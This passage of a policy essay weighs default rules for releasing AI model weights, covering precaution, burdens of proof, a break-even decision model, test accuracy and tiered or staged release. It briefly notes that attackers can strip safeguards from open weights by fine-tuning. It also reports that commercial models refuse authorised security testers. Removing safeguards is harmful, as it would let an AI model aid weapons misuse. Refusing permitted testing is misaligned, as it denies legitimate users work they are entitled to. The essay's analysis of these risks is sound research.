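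This consistency requirement creates difficulties for both sides when applied to weights. A rule to prevent any mass-casualty harm with a plausible mechanism would count against release, because a model might help somebody make a pathogen. It would also count against withholding, because researchers without the weights might fail to develop a vaccine in time. A supporter could avoid the contradiction by requiring evidence that each step of the mechanism works. The rule would then probably permit withholding, but it might also permit release, because the trial by Hong and colleagues could not establish even that language models help novices complete the laboratory work. To restrict release without also ruling out withholding, a precautionary rule has to require an amount of evidence between these two levels, and it is not clear that there is much room between them. Steel's preference for less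 burdensome precautions also counts against withholding a model permanently where a delay, or access for vetted researchers, would do as well.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's attempt to identify a core precautionary principle. It argues that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than his principle does, and that ranking precautionary principles by strength makes little sense. If so, supporters of a precautionary default for weights have to defend a particular rule, with a stated burden and standard of proof, rather than appeal to "the" precautionary principle.

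### From precaution to model weights

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed case for withholding some weights. They accepted that open source had brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI, and thought that the AI of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. They were concerned about models they expected soon afterwards, which might help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that publishing such models would probably help attackers more than defenders, and that many of the benefits of openness could be achieved in safer ways.

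The claim about attackers and defenders is crucial because openness in traditional software tends to favour defenders. Seger and colleagues give several reasons to expect models to be different. Attackers can remove safeguards, add dangerous abilities through fine-tuning, and use the weights to help them discover exploits. Defenders need much time and money to research a model's flaws, and often have no straightforward fix. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, it can't make anyone switch, and malicious users have good reason to keep the old one.

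Seger and colleagues base these arguments on how attack and defence work, and do not measure the balance between them. Kapoor and colleagues, writing a few months later, expected defenders to keep their advantage in finding software flaws. Both groups could be right about different threats, since protecting a population against a new virus takes longer than patching a company's software.

Because others can modify published weights, Seger and colleagues also want developers' risk assessments to cover what someone could turn the model into. They want governments to use licensing, liability or fines to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

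However, they do not give a complete default rule. They say that some models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially", and that rigorous risk assessments should inform each decision. A developer whose rigorous assessment is inconclusive would not learn from this whether to publish.

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommends opening a model only when there is credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks effectively. It concludes that developers should not release a model at all if they cannot do so safely. Access would widen in tiers as the evidence of safety improved. The rule covers only advanced general-purpose models, so most systems could stay open, and developers would not have to withdraw models they had already published.

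Even here the wording is inconsistent. The introduction proposes withholding or restricting a model "when credible threats to misuse exist", which lets the developer publish if there is no credible evidence of either danger or safety. In the same case, the requirement of credible evidence of mitigation keeps the weights private. The rest of the argument supports the stricter reading, especially the warning that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

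*Beyond the Binary* also explains why one developer's caution may achieve little. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher on an aggregate of general capability benchmarks. The comparison shows that a developer can withhold a model for safety reasons while a competitor publishes one of similar general ability. It is not evidence that R1 was dangerous, because the benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons. Supporters conclude from such cases that all developers should meet a common standard. But as Krikorian's point about foreign developers implies, a standard enforced in only one country would leave much of this problem in place.

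### The affirmative safety case

*Affirmative Safety*, a 2024 paper by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, proposes a way for companies to demonstrate safety. Companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have to present a positive case that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The technical evidence could cover the model's outputs, its internal workings and how the company trained it. The company could also present evidence about its own organisation, such as its information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to an emergency.

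The proposal covers advanced AI in general, but publishing weights would remove much of this second kind of support. Protecting weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and an emergency team cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. A safety case for publication therefore has to depend almost entirely on what the model cannot do, even after others have modified it, and on obstacles attackers would still face elsewhere.

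*Beyond the Binary* recommends the safety-case method used by the UK's AI Security Institute, which connects precise claims to evidence through explicit arguments. For example, a developer might claim that publishing its model would not materially increase a novice's chance of making a pathogen. It could support this by showing that it had removed the relevant material from the training data, that specialists had tried and failed to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, and that existing open models already gave as much help as its model still could. A reviewer could then ask whether the specialists had as much time and money as a real attacker would. Critics can test specific claims like these, but a neatly organised case can still rest on false premises or omit the route that an attacker eventually takes.

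### Acting early or waiting

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act on limited evidence, they may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a harm may occur while society is unprepared or when it is too late to prevent it.

The dilemma doesn't favour either default. Supporters of precaution resolve it by arguing that a government can lift a restriction later but cannot reverse a release. This is a good reason to delay when better evidence is coming, such as the results of a trial due in six months. It is a weaker reason when nobody is collecting the evidence, because the delay could then continue indefinitely. Restrictions may also be harder to lift than this argument assumes, because companies that sell access to closed models would profit from keeping them.

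Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that waiting for evidence is not neutral, because a very high standard of evidence for regulation leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose which findings to disclose, and researchers can more easily study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. A new and diffuse danger may therefore produce little evidence even if it is serious. They also note that defenders of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s used calls for better evidence to delay regulation.

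The tobacco comparison shows why a company might exploit doubt, but not that the doubt about model weights is manufactured. By the mid-1960s there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry disputed it. By contrast, the evidence on AI and pandemics is thin, and independent researchers say so.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They do not conclude that developers should keep all weights private until they prove them safe, and a government could adopt all of these rules and keep a presumption of openness. Their argument therefore strongly supports putting the burden of production on developers. Supporters who want developers to bear the burden of persuasion as well need the further claim that a mistaken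 release would be worse than a mistaken refusal.

### A standard that someone can meet

No developer can prove that its weights will never contribute to a disaster, so a burden of proof that required this would amount to a ban. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that even a careful approach may not guarantee perfect safety. It calls for release to be "sufficiently safe" but leaves the thresholds to AI safety institutes and other experts.

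The standard has to concern marginal risk. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than one in twenty novices who had only the internet completed the core sequence, so the internet alone would fail a test that kept a model private whenever more than one novice in a hundred succeeded with it.

A standard based on marginal risk can still be very demanding. Suppose a regulator asked the developer to show, with the usual 95 percent confidence interval, that its model raises a novice's chance of completing such a sequence by no more than half. If the model made no difference and novices succeeded about as often as the internet group did, the trial would need roughly 1,300 people to have an even chance of meeting that standard, more than eight times as many as Hong and colleagues enrolled. A developer that had to run such a trial for each release would probably stop publishing its best models,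 including the harmless ones.

Supporters can reply that large trials are not the only form of proof. If a model cannot answer the basic questions that any weapons project would involve, even after specialists have fine-tuned it, its developer can make its case cheaply. The burden would then be light for weak models and heavy for strong ones, which is the purpose of a precautionary rule. Such evidence helps least with the most disputed models, because they can answer the basic questions.

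Other regulators work with standards that call for judgement. An American pesticide maker must show that its product will not have "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", and the Environmental Protection Agency asks applicants for more than 100 studies and tests. But toxicologists have had decades to agree on which studies are informative. Evaluators of AI models still disagree about which tests are informative, so a regulator that copied the pesticide rule today would lack the agreed tests needed to apply it.

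A rule must also settle what happens if the regulator does not decide. Sachs notes that, before 1962, American law treated a new drug as approved unless the government issued an order against it. Congress then required explicit approval. An understaffed AI regulator would allow the release of every model under the old arrangement and keep every model private under the newer one, so the choice of default can matter most when the regulator is weakest.

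### Who checks the proof

A developer that must prove safety also has a reason to produce favourable evidence. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel discuss OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. The company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues grant that this may seem sensible, but object that the comparison shifts as other models improve and that OpenAI applied its own framework without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

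Developers supply the safety evidence on their own models, which is a serious weakness in any rule they also administer themselves. A presumption of openness does not fix this, because an objector who has to prove danger depends on many of the same tests, and the developer may have even less reason to conduct them well. Drug companies also supply the data on their own products, but a regulator specifies what they must show, reviews the results and can refuse approval. An equivalent for weights would need an outside reviewer with access to the model and the authority to block its release.

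Such a reviewer could fail too. Sachs concedes that government review may be only a "fig leaf" when an agency lacks money and staff, and cites the lax oversight that preceded the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Even a competent reviewer would face disagreement among experts. *Beyond the Binary* compares two 2025 reports on AI and biology, one from the US National Academies and the other from RAND. Both found that making a biological weapon with AI still required considerable expertise. But the National Academies focused on specialised tools for biological design, while RAND examined general language models and conveyed much greater urgency. A reviewer who relied on only one report could reach a different decision depending on which one it was.

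### Evidence that would justify release

Seger and colleagues say that models too risky to publish at first may become safe to publish as society grows more resilient and developers improve their safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* asks for tests against specific threats and suggests that better ways of tracing how models are used might one day allow developers to release more capable ones. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues would accept a case that risk stays below the regulator's threshold. These conditions identify the right kinds of evidence, but a developer could not tell from them when it had done enough.

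The argument's premises imply concessions that its supporters don't state. Seger and colleagues base much of their case on openness helping attackers more than defenders, so if a study showed the reverse for a particular threat, they should drop their objection for that threat. The same applies if equally capable weights are already public and a new release adds little. If vetted researchers with restricted access kept missing flaws that outsiders found in open models, it would also be harder to claim that restricted access preserves most of the benefits of openness.

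Better probability estimates would change the minds of some supporters but not others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, which applies when people cannot assign precise probabilities. The other is risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known, and which the paper describes as the better foundation for the precautionary principle. A supporter motivated only by ambiguity aversion should return to ordinary cost-benefit analysis once researchers can credibly estimate the probability of harm. A risk-avoidant supporter might still withhold a model with a known 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, even if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harm.

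If investigators find no serious attempts to misuse a released model over several years, and they probably would have noticed any, that should also count as some evidence, though not proof, that a similar model would be safe to publish. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people had both the motive and the means to misuse the model, and on how likely investigators were to catch them.

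## A decision model of the two defaults

Advocates of openness and supporters of precaution disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous and about how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to withhold a safe one. A short calculation separates these two disagreements and shows how accurate a test must be before its result should change a release decision.

### The break-even probability

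Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given what people know before release. Let B be the gain from releasing the model if it is safe, and L the net loss from releasing it if it is dangerous. Both compare release with withholding, so withholding has a value of zero. The expected value of release is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

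Release is the better choice when its expected value is above zero. This is true when B is greater than p × (B + L), or equivalently, when p is below the break-even probability B/(B + L).

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 1 and L is 30, so a dangerous release does thirty times as much harm as a safe one does good. The break-even probability is then 1/31, or 3.2 percent. If p is 5 percent, the expected value of release is 0.95 − 1.50 = −0.55, and the developer should withhold the weights. If p is 2 percent, the expected value is 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38, and the developer should publish them.

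Only the ratio of L to B affects the threshold. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) likewise argues that, in trials, multiplying the consequences on both sides of the comparison by the same factor does not change which side is larger. High stakes alone therefore do not justify caution, because a model capable enough to do great harm may also do great good.

The break-even probability is also a standard of proof. With these numbers, an objector should have to show that the probability of danger is above 3.2 percent, or a developer should have to show that the model is at least 96.8 percent likely to be safe, which is the same cut-off. The civil courts' standard of "more probable than not" would suit the release of weights only if L were no larger than B. Kaplow asks which standards of proof would best serve social welfare, and finds that the right one for permitting future conduct could be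 almost anything, depending on the harm and benefit at stake. In his example, a driving examiner should want to be surer about someone who will carry hazardous substances than about an ordinary driver.

The default rule barely affects this calculation because the decision-maker already has a value for p. Kaplow remarks that in his own version the default matters only when the two sides balance exactly. People argue over defaults because they don't have a value for p. Adopting a presumption of openness is then like assuming that p is below the break-even point for an untested model, and adopting a precautionary default is like assuming that it is above.

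### What a test result should change

A test's detection rate is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe models it flags. Calculating how much a result should change p requires both rates.

Among 1,000 models that each have a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, about 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. A test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones would pass 10 dangerous models and 855 safe ones. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers p from 5 percent to 1.2 percent. That is below the threshold of 3.2 percent, so the developer may publish.

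If the test detected only 30 percent of dangerous models, 35 of them would pass along with the same 855 safe ones. A clean result would then lower p only to 3.9 percent, and the weights should stay private. In either case, the developer could truthfully report that its model had passed a danger test.

The same arithmetic applies to an objector. If p starts at 2 percent, the developer would publish without a test. An alarm from the test with 80 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms raises p to 14 percent, which reverses the decision. An alarm from a test with 30 percent detection and 20 percent false alarms raises p only to 3.0 percent, so the developer may still publish. If this weaker test had a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, its alarm would raise p to 5.8 percent and stop the release.

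For each test there is a range of starting probabilities within which its result can change the decision:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | An alarm stops release if p was above | A clean result permits release if p was below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.4% | 13% |
| 30% | 10% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 30% | 20% | 2.2% | 3.7% |

Outside that range, the developer would do the same thing whatever the result, so the test is not worth running for this decision. Doctors face a similar choice between withholding treatment, testing, and treating at once, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two threshold probabilities for making it. For weights, a rule that puts the burden of proof on one side but accepts only weak tests may determine the outcome before anyone runs them.

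A good test is worth a lot within its range. At a p of 5 percent, withholding every model is worth zero. Releasing only the models that pass the 80 percent test is worth about 0.56 per model tested, which is 0.855 from safe models minus 0.30 from dangerous models that pass. That is more than half the gain from releasing a model known to be safe.

Real detection rates are hard to establish because evaluators have no set of models already known to be dangerous. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat the most dangerous ability found by a set of tests as a lower limit on what the model can do. In their theoretical model, tests are more likely to detect that a system has crossed a danger threshold if the tests are more sensitive or the system is further past the threshold. If sensitivity is the same at every level, tests that detect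 80 percent of systems at a given distance past the threshold will detect only about 30 percent of systems a little over a fifth as far past it. Tests are therefore least reliable for borderline models, where developers need them most.

### Substitutes and delay

Suppose that people can already download a comparable model, and that this reduces L from 30 to 6. The threshold rises to 1/7, or 14.3 percent, so a developer may publish a model with a p of 5 percent without testing it. Even the alarm that raised p from 2 to 14.0 percent would not stop the release, because p would still be just below the threshold.

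But a substitute can also reduce the benefits. If the existing model already meets most people's needs and B falls from 1 to 0.2, the threshold returns to 3.2 percent. So advocates who cite a substitute to show that a release adds little danger also have to show that the release still adds much benefit.

A substitute may also be available to some people and not to others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups would take to get an equivalent capability if a developer restricted its model. Skilled attackers might steal weights or distil a closed model, while defenders with few resources often have to wait. In the paper's illustrative baseline, skilled attackers take 1.05 years on average and these defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute. If the model were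 equally useful to both groups, releasing it immediately would therefore add more to the defenders' capability at the one-year mark than to the attackers'.

This result does not settle whether to release. Casual attackers, who would hardly look for a substitute, gain almost the full capability from publication. Commey also gives a case where defenders find substitutes much faster than skilled attackers. Release then adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'. The time each group needs to find a substitute is one of six quantities he lists as unmeasured.

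A developer that withholds a model can release it later, so B is the benefit lost through delay, not the model's whole value. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) likewise weighs the protection that a delay can give defenders against the benefits lost by waiting. Suppose that waiting six months would forgo a benefit of 0.1 and reveal for certain whether a model was dangerous. Immediate release would then be better only if p were below 0.1/30.1, or about 0.3 percent. If nobody learned anything or improved any defences in those months, the developer would face the same risk afterwards.

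Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises an argument by Joshua Gans that slowing AI down makes little sense because people cannot easily assess harms such as job losses until AI is in use. The argument is weaker where deployment is irreversible, as it is with published weights.

### Who should produce the evidence

So far the model has assumed that the evidence is already available. In practice someone has to pay for it, and the placement of the burden of proof affects who does. Hay and Spier (1997) study this as a problem of cost in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, where "burden of proof" means the burden of production.

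They assume that both parties to a lawsuit know what the evidence shows and that either could present it to the court. The party with the burden of proof will present favourable evidence, because it would otherwise lose, but has no reason to pay to present unfavourable evidence. The other party never presents evidence, because doing so would not change the outcome. The court can therefore keep costs down by multiplying each party's cost of producing evidence by the probability that the evidence would support that party, and placing the burden on the party with the lower result.

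If 5 percent of models are dangerous, an objector with the burden of proof would have to produce evidence in 5 percent of cases, while a developer with the burden would have to do so in 95 percent. The objector should therefore carry the burden unless producing evidence costs it more than 19 times what it costs the developer. Before release, the objector's costs are usually that much higher, because outside researchers without the weights cannot fine-tune them to see what an attacker could do. Hay and Spier describe a comparable case in American tax disputes, where the tax authority is the plaintiff but the taxpayer has to produce the evidence because he has better access to his own finances.

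A regulator could reduce the difference in costs by demanding the weights and test records, but the difference would not disappear, because someone who does not know which files matter has to search through all of them. Hay and Spier count that search as part of the cost.

Their model leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, which is the largest loss at stake in the dispute over weights. In the model, the court reaches the right answer whichever side bears the burden, so only the expense of presenting evidence matters. A developer often doesn't know whether its AI model is dangerous until it has run the tests, and even then the result may be wrong. When a mistaken release does thirty times as much harm as a safe one does good, it can be worth paying for evidence from several sources instead of choosing the cheapest.

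The prediction that each side will present only favourable evidence matters more. Suppose a developer has to show safety, p starts at 5 percent, and the developer runs five independent tests, each with an 80 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false alarm rate. It reports only one clean result. A regulator who thinks this was the only test will put p at 1.2 percent and allow the release. But about 67 percent of dangerous models would pass at least one of the five tests, as would nearly every safe one. A regulator who knew how the developer had chosen the result would put p at 3.4 percent and refuse. Developers should therefore have to register their tests in advance and report every result.

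If objectors carry the burden, the selection is reversed, because researchers who want to stop a release have a reason to publish alarming results and ignore clean ones. A regulator with a small budget also has to choose its cases. Kaplow notes that enforcers who face a stricter standard of proof, and care most about their success rate, may pursue fewer cases and put more effort into each. An AI regulator that reacted this way would investigate a few suspicious models thoroughly and let the others through unexamined.

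Courts can place the burden of proof on different parties for different issues in the same case. In a debt suit, for example, the borrower has to show that he has already paid, because he can produce a receipt. A release rule could divide the burden in the same way. The developer can most easily show what its model does after hostile fine-tuning. Outside researchers can test existing open models to provide evidence on whether they could substitute for the new one. Regulators are better placed to collect reports of misuse and to know whether foreign developers are about to publish something similar. Commey also assigns different evidence to different groups, and wants security teams to report how long they take to produce a working patch after getting access to a model.

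No group has a strong reason to measure what people lose when a developer withholds a model. A company that sells access to a closed model gains nothing from showing that the public would be better off with the weights. The people who would benefit may not know it. If the rule requires nobody to estimate B, decision-makers will probably set B too low.

The burden of proof can also change which models developers build. Kaplow points out that approval rules influence drug companies' research long before the companies apply to sell anything. A strict rule for weights could encourage developers to remove dangerous material from their training data, or discourage them from training open models at all. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a lawsuit concerns one party's conduct, placing the burden on the other party has the greatest effect on incentives.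 This is a reason not to give the developer the burden in a lawsuit over whether it took enough care, but it has less bearing on a decision about unreleased weights, where the immediate question is whether the model would do harm.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula needs defensible values for p and L, which may not exist. Commey's more detailed model shows how much the result can depend on the analyst's choices. He compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Keeping the AI model under the developer's control was best in 18.3 percent of them. This share fell to 7.7 percent when he narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32.3 percent when he widened them. Open weights with safeguards was the best policy most often in all three versions. These shares are not probabilities, because he chose the ranges to illustrate competing mechanisms and did not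 estimate them from data.

The break-even rule is useful even when nobody trusts the numbers, because it shows what each side has to believe. Someone who wants to publish a model with a p of 5 percent must think that a dangerous release would do less than 19 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Someone who accepts a ratio of 30 and wants to publish must think that p is below 3.2 percent. People who want opposite rules can then find out whether they disagree about the model or about the value of openness.

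Averages are a poor guide to L if the harms have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme outcomes account for much of the expected loss. An L of 30 could mean that 99 in 100 dangerous releases cause a loss of 1 and the other causes a loss of about 2,900. If the extreme outcome followed one dangerous release in 1,000 instead, L would fall to 3.9 and the threshold would rise to 20 percent. If it followed one in 10, L would be 291 and the threshold 0.3 percent. A few dozen releases would be too few to reliably distinguish the first two cases. For some heavy-tailed distributions the average loss is infinite, so the formula rules out release at any p above zero.

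Adding gains and losses also hides who receives them. The gains from a release go to its developer, its users and their customers, while a pandemic would kill people who had never heard of the model. A positive total does not compensate the people killed. Even people who accept the total as the right measure for society cannot expect a developer to maximise it. If a company received the whole gain from publishing but bore only a tenth of the loss, its threshold would be 25 percent instead of 3.2 percent, and it would publish even after the alarm that raised p to 14 percent.

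Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that companies adopt a risky new technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it causes. But Commey notes that a company earning subscription revenue from a closed model may restrict it more than society should want. This is another reason to have someone other than the developer judge whether the developer has met the burden of proof, whichever default applies.

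### Expected value and maximin

People who distrust the probabilities can use maximin, a rule that doesn't use them and selects the option with the best worst case. In the example, the worst result of releasing is a loss of 30 and the worst result of withholding is zero, so withholding is always the maximin choice. This is true even if p is one in a million, when the expected value of release is almost the full gain of 1.

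Maximin is appealing because it requires only a ranking of the possible outcomes, which suits the conditions Gardiner set for precaution. But evidence can hardly affect the result. A clean test makes the worst case less likely but still possible, so the maximin choice would still be to keep the weights private.

Maximin also depends heavily on which outcomes people list. Suppose withholding the weights might leave defenders unable to stop an attack that would cause a loss of 40. The worst case of withholding is now worse than the worst case of release, so maximin requires release, however unlikely the attack is. Each side can therefore get the answer it wants by describing a bad enough outcome of the other side's policy.

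A less extreme rule keeps probabilities but uses the least favourable one that people consider credible. Suppose experts agree only that p lies between 1 and 10 percent. At 10 percent, the expected value of release is −2.1, so a cautious decision-maker would withhold the weights. A clean result from the test with 80 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms would lower the range to between 0.2 and 2.4 percent, which is entirely below 3.2 percent, so even the cautious decision-maker could publish. This rule lets a developer meet the burden of proof with a good test, but the parties still have to agree on the upper limit. If it were 20 percent, the same result would lower it only to 5.3 percent, and the weights would stay private.

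## Rules between the two defaults

Many proposals for model weights fit neither default exactly. Some presume openness for weak models and caution for strong ones, while others give the weights to a few people before everyone else. It helps to compare these rules by what triggers them, who must produce evidence, how strong that evidence must be, and what happens if it is inconclusive. The proposals tend to specify the trigger in detail but barely address inconclusive evidence, although default rules exist to settle that case.

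### A burden that moves at a threshold

Under a threshold rule, developers may publish less capable models by default, but must show that any model above the threshold is safe. Thresholds are already common in companies' own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists thresholds and conditions for halting deployment among the features shared by the policies of Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others. In December 2026 DeepSeek also set conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

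A regulator can base the threshold on something easy to observe. The European Union, for example, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power. The regulator can also use test results, which reflect the danger more directly but are often inconclusive. Someone then has to prove whether the model has crossed the threshold. Developers can publish borderline models if the regulator has the burden of proof, but not if they have it themselves. A threshold therefore limits the dispute over defaults to fewer models but doesn't settle it.

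The policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes releasing the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction as irresponsible, and it calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation of models *suspected* of that capability. It does not say what should happen to a model that is still under suspicion after the tests. The paper also calls for a cost-benefit analysis of each release, but that analysis would need an estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous, which the tests failed to provide.

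The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that an ability tolerable in a closed model can be too dangerous in an open one, so open weights should have lower thresholds. Developers can assess a closed model as customers will use it, with refusals and monitoring in place. For an open model, they have to assess what a well-resourced team could get out of it by fine-tuning, because that team could share the altered model with people who lacked the skill to make it.

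The framework also lets the threshold depend on how well a society can withstand misuse, for example on whether DNA suppliers must screen orders. This makes sense for a service that operates in one country. But people everywhere can download published weights, so a developer would have to consider the least prepared places as well as its own country.

The amount of testing the framework recommends depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light measures. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A relative measure can call for too little testing as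 the frontier advances. If closed models become dangerous this year, an open model that trails them by a year will be dangerous next year, but it may still count as well below the frontier. A threshold at a fixed level of capability avoids this problem.

### Tiers of access

Under a tiered rule, the developer's evidence determines who gets access and in what form. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, *Beyond the Binary* suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them a copy of the weights. The paper accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

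Inconclusive evidence has a milder effect under this rule than under a precautionary default, because the AI model can stay in a narrow access tier instead of staying entirely private. In the decision model, suppose that access for vetted researchers brings 40 percent of the benefit of full publication and 5 percent of the loss. With the same gain of 1, loss of 30 and 5 percent chance of danger as before, restricted access has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 1.5, or about 0.31, compared with −0.55 for full publication and zero for withholding. Restricted access is the best of the three options whenever the probability of danger is between about 2 and 21 percent.

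These figures assume that the researchers keep the weights to themselves. With a 20 percent chance of a leak, the upper limit would fall from 21 to about 7 percent. A sandbox reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs to run the model on its own computers.

Vetted access could also solve a problem that closed services create for defenders. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that commercial models regularly refuse to help security testers attack systems that the testers have written permission to attack. Testers currently have to run open weights to do this work reliably. The firm thinks tiered access, with real accountability for those who receive it, is probably better than either unrestricted models or services that the provider can downgrade without notice. How well it would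 work depends on whether vetters admit small security teams as readily as large ones.

### A waiting period before publication

A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend this for every developer that plans to make weights downloadable. They say the developer should hold the weights back until no substantial risks or harms have emerged "over a sufficient time period", and then publish them only if it is confident enough in its management of safety risks and misuse. They expect this confidence to be hardest to establish for the most capable models, which should have the longest and deepest evaluations.

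Because the rule requires confidence, the weights stay private if six months pass without incident but the developer is still unsure. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a similar rule, under which developers may release weights after a closed period if they are confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. Both rules amount to a precautionary default with a trial period. A rule that let the developer publish after the wait unless someone had found a serious problem would instead be a presumption of openness with a delay.

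During the wait, the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans, which Casper and colleagues give as the main reason for deploying in stages. But a period without detected misuse is weak evidence that open weights would be safe, because a hosted model has its filters switched on and people with bad intentions know the company may be watching. Suppose a dangerous model would attract an average of one serious attempt at misuse a year and the developer would notice half of these attempts. Six months would then pass without a detection about 78 percent of the time. In the decision model, even if safe models never caused a false alarm, six months without a detection would lower the probability of danger only from 5 to 3.9 percent, still above the 3.2 percent at which publication breaks even. The developer would learn more by fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards and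 then testing it than by waiting.

The waiting period has no agreed length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a system's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A leak can end the wait early. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is a recent example of staged release. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI co-wrote, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, other users then got access, and the company published the weights after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. A rule that requires a developer to complete evaluations also has to specify which results would stop the release.

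### Comparison with weights already public

A comparison rule lets a developer publish if equally capable weights are already public. The reasoning is that withholding a near-duplicate achieves little, because anyone who wants to misuse the new model can download the old one. The developer normally has to produce the comparison, since it is asking for permission on that basis. If the comparison is inconclusive, the decision returns to whichever default was in force.

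OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b are an example of such evidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably, so a comparison rule would have favoured release. But the best models on the test, some of them open, were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The comparison could show that gpt-oss-120b added little to the ability already available from open models, but not that it was safe to make this level of ability public.

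The choice of baseline can determine whether a release passes. In *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes comparing a new release with closed models as well as other available tools. Since the leading open models trail the best closed ones, almost any open release would pass a comparison based on capability alone. But the provider of a closed model can refuse an attacker's requests, so a fair comparison has to count what attackers can actually get from the closed model.

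Buytaert makes the comparison part of a broader presumption of openness. Before blocking a release, a government would need clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Otherwise the developer could publish the model. Developers would still have to test their models, and companies that build products on them would be responsible for controlling what those products can do. These duties would help against careless companies, but an attacker who builds his own software can ignore them. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence of an open model that met his condition for blocking, though he thought one eventually would.

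Even with a fair baseline, small increases can add up over successive releases. Suppose five developers publish models in turn, each 10 percent above the last on some measure of capability. If the public level starts at 100, it rises to 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161. If serious danger began at 150, the fifth release would cross that line, though its developer could truthfully say it had added only 10 percent.

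A regulator could prevent this by comparing every release with the starting level of 100 and allowing a total increase of, say, 25 percent. The regulator would then permit the first two releases and refuse the third. But if a developer in another country published a model at 133 anyway, refusing other models at that level would protect hardly anyone. Updating the baseline to 133 would avoid these refusals but allow the level to keep rising.

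The best compromise is probably to let developers match what is already public but require separate proof of safety for anything that exceeds it. The public level could then rise without such proof only if a developer was not covered by the rule or its tests missed an improvement. Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework also recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed what the release threshold should be.

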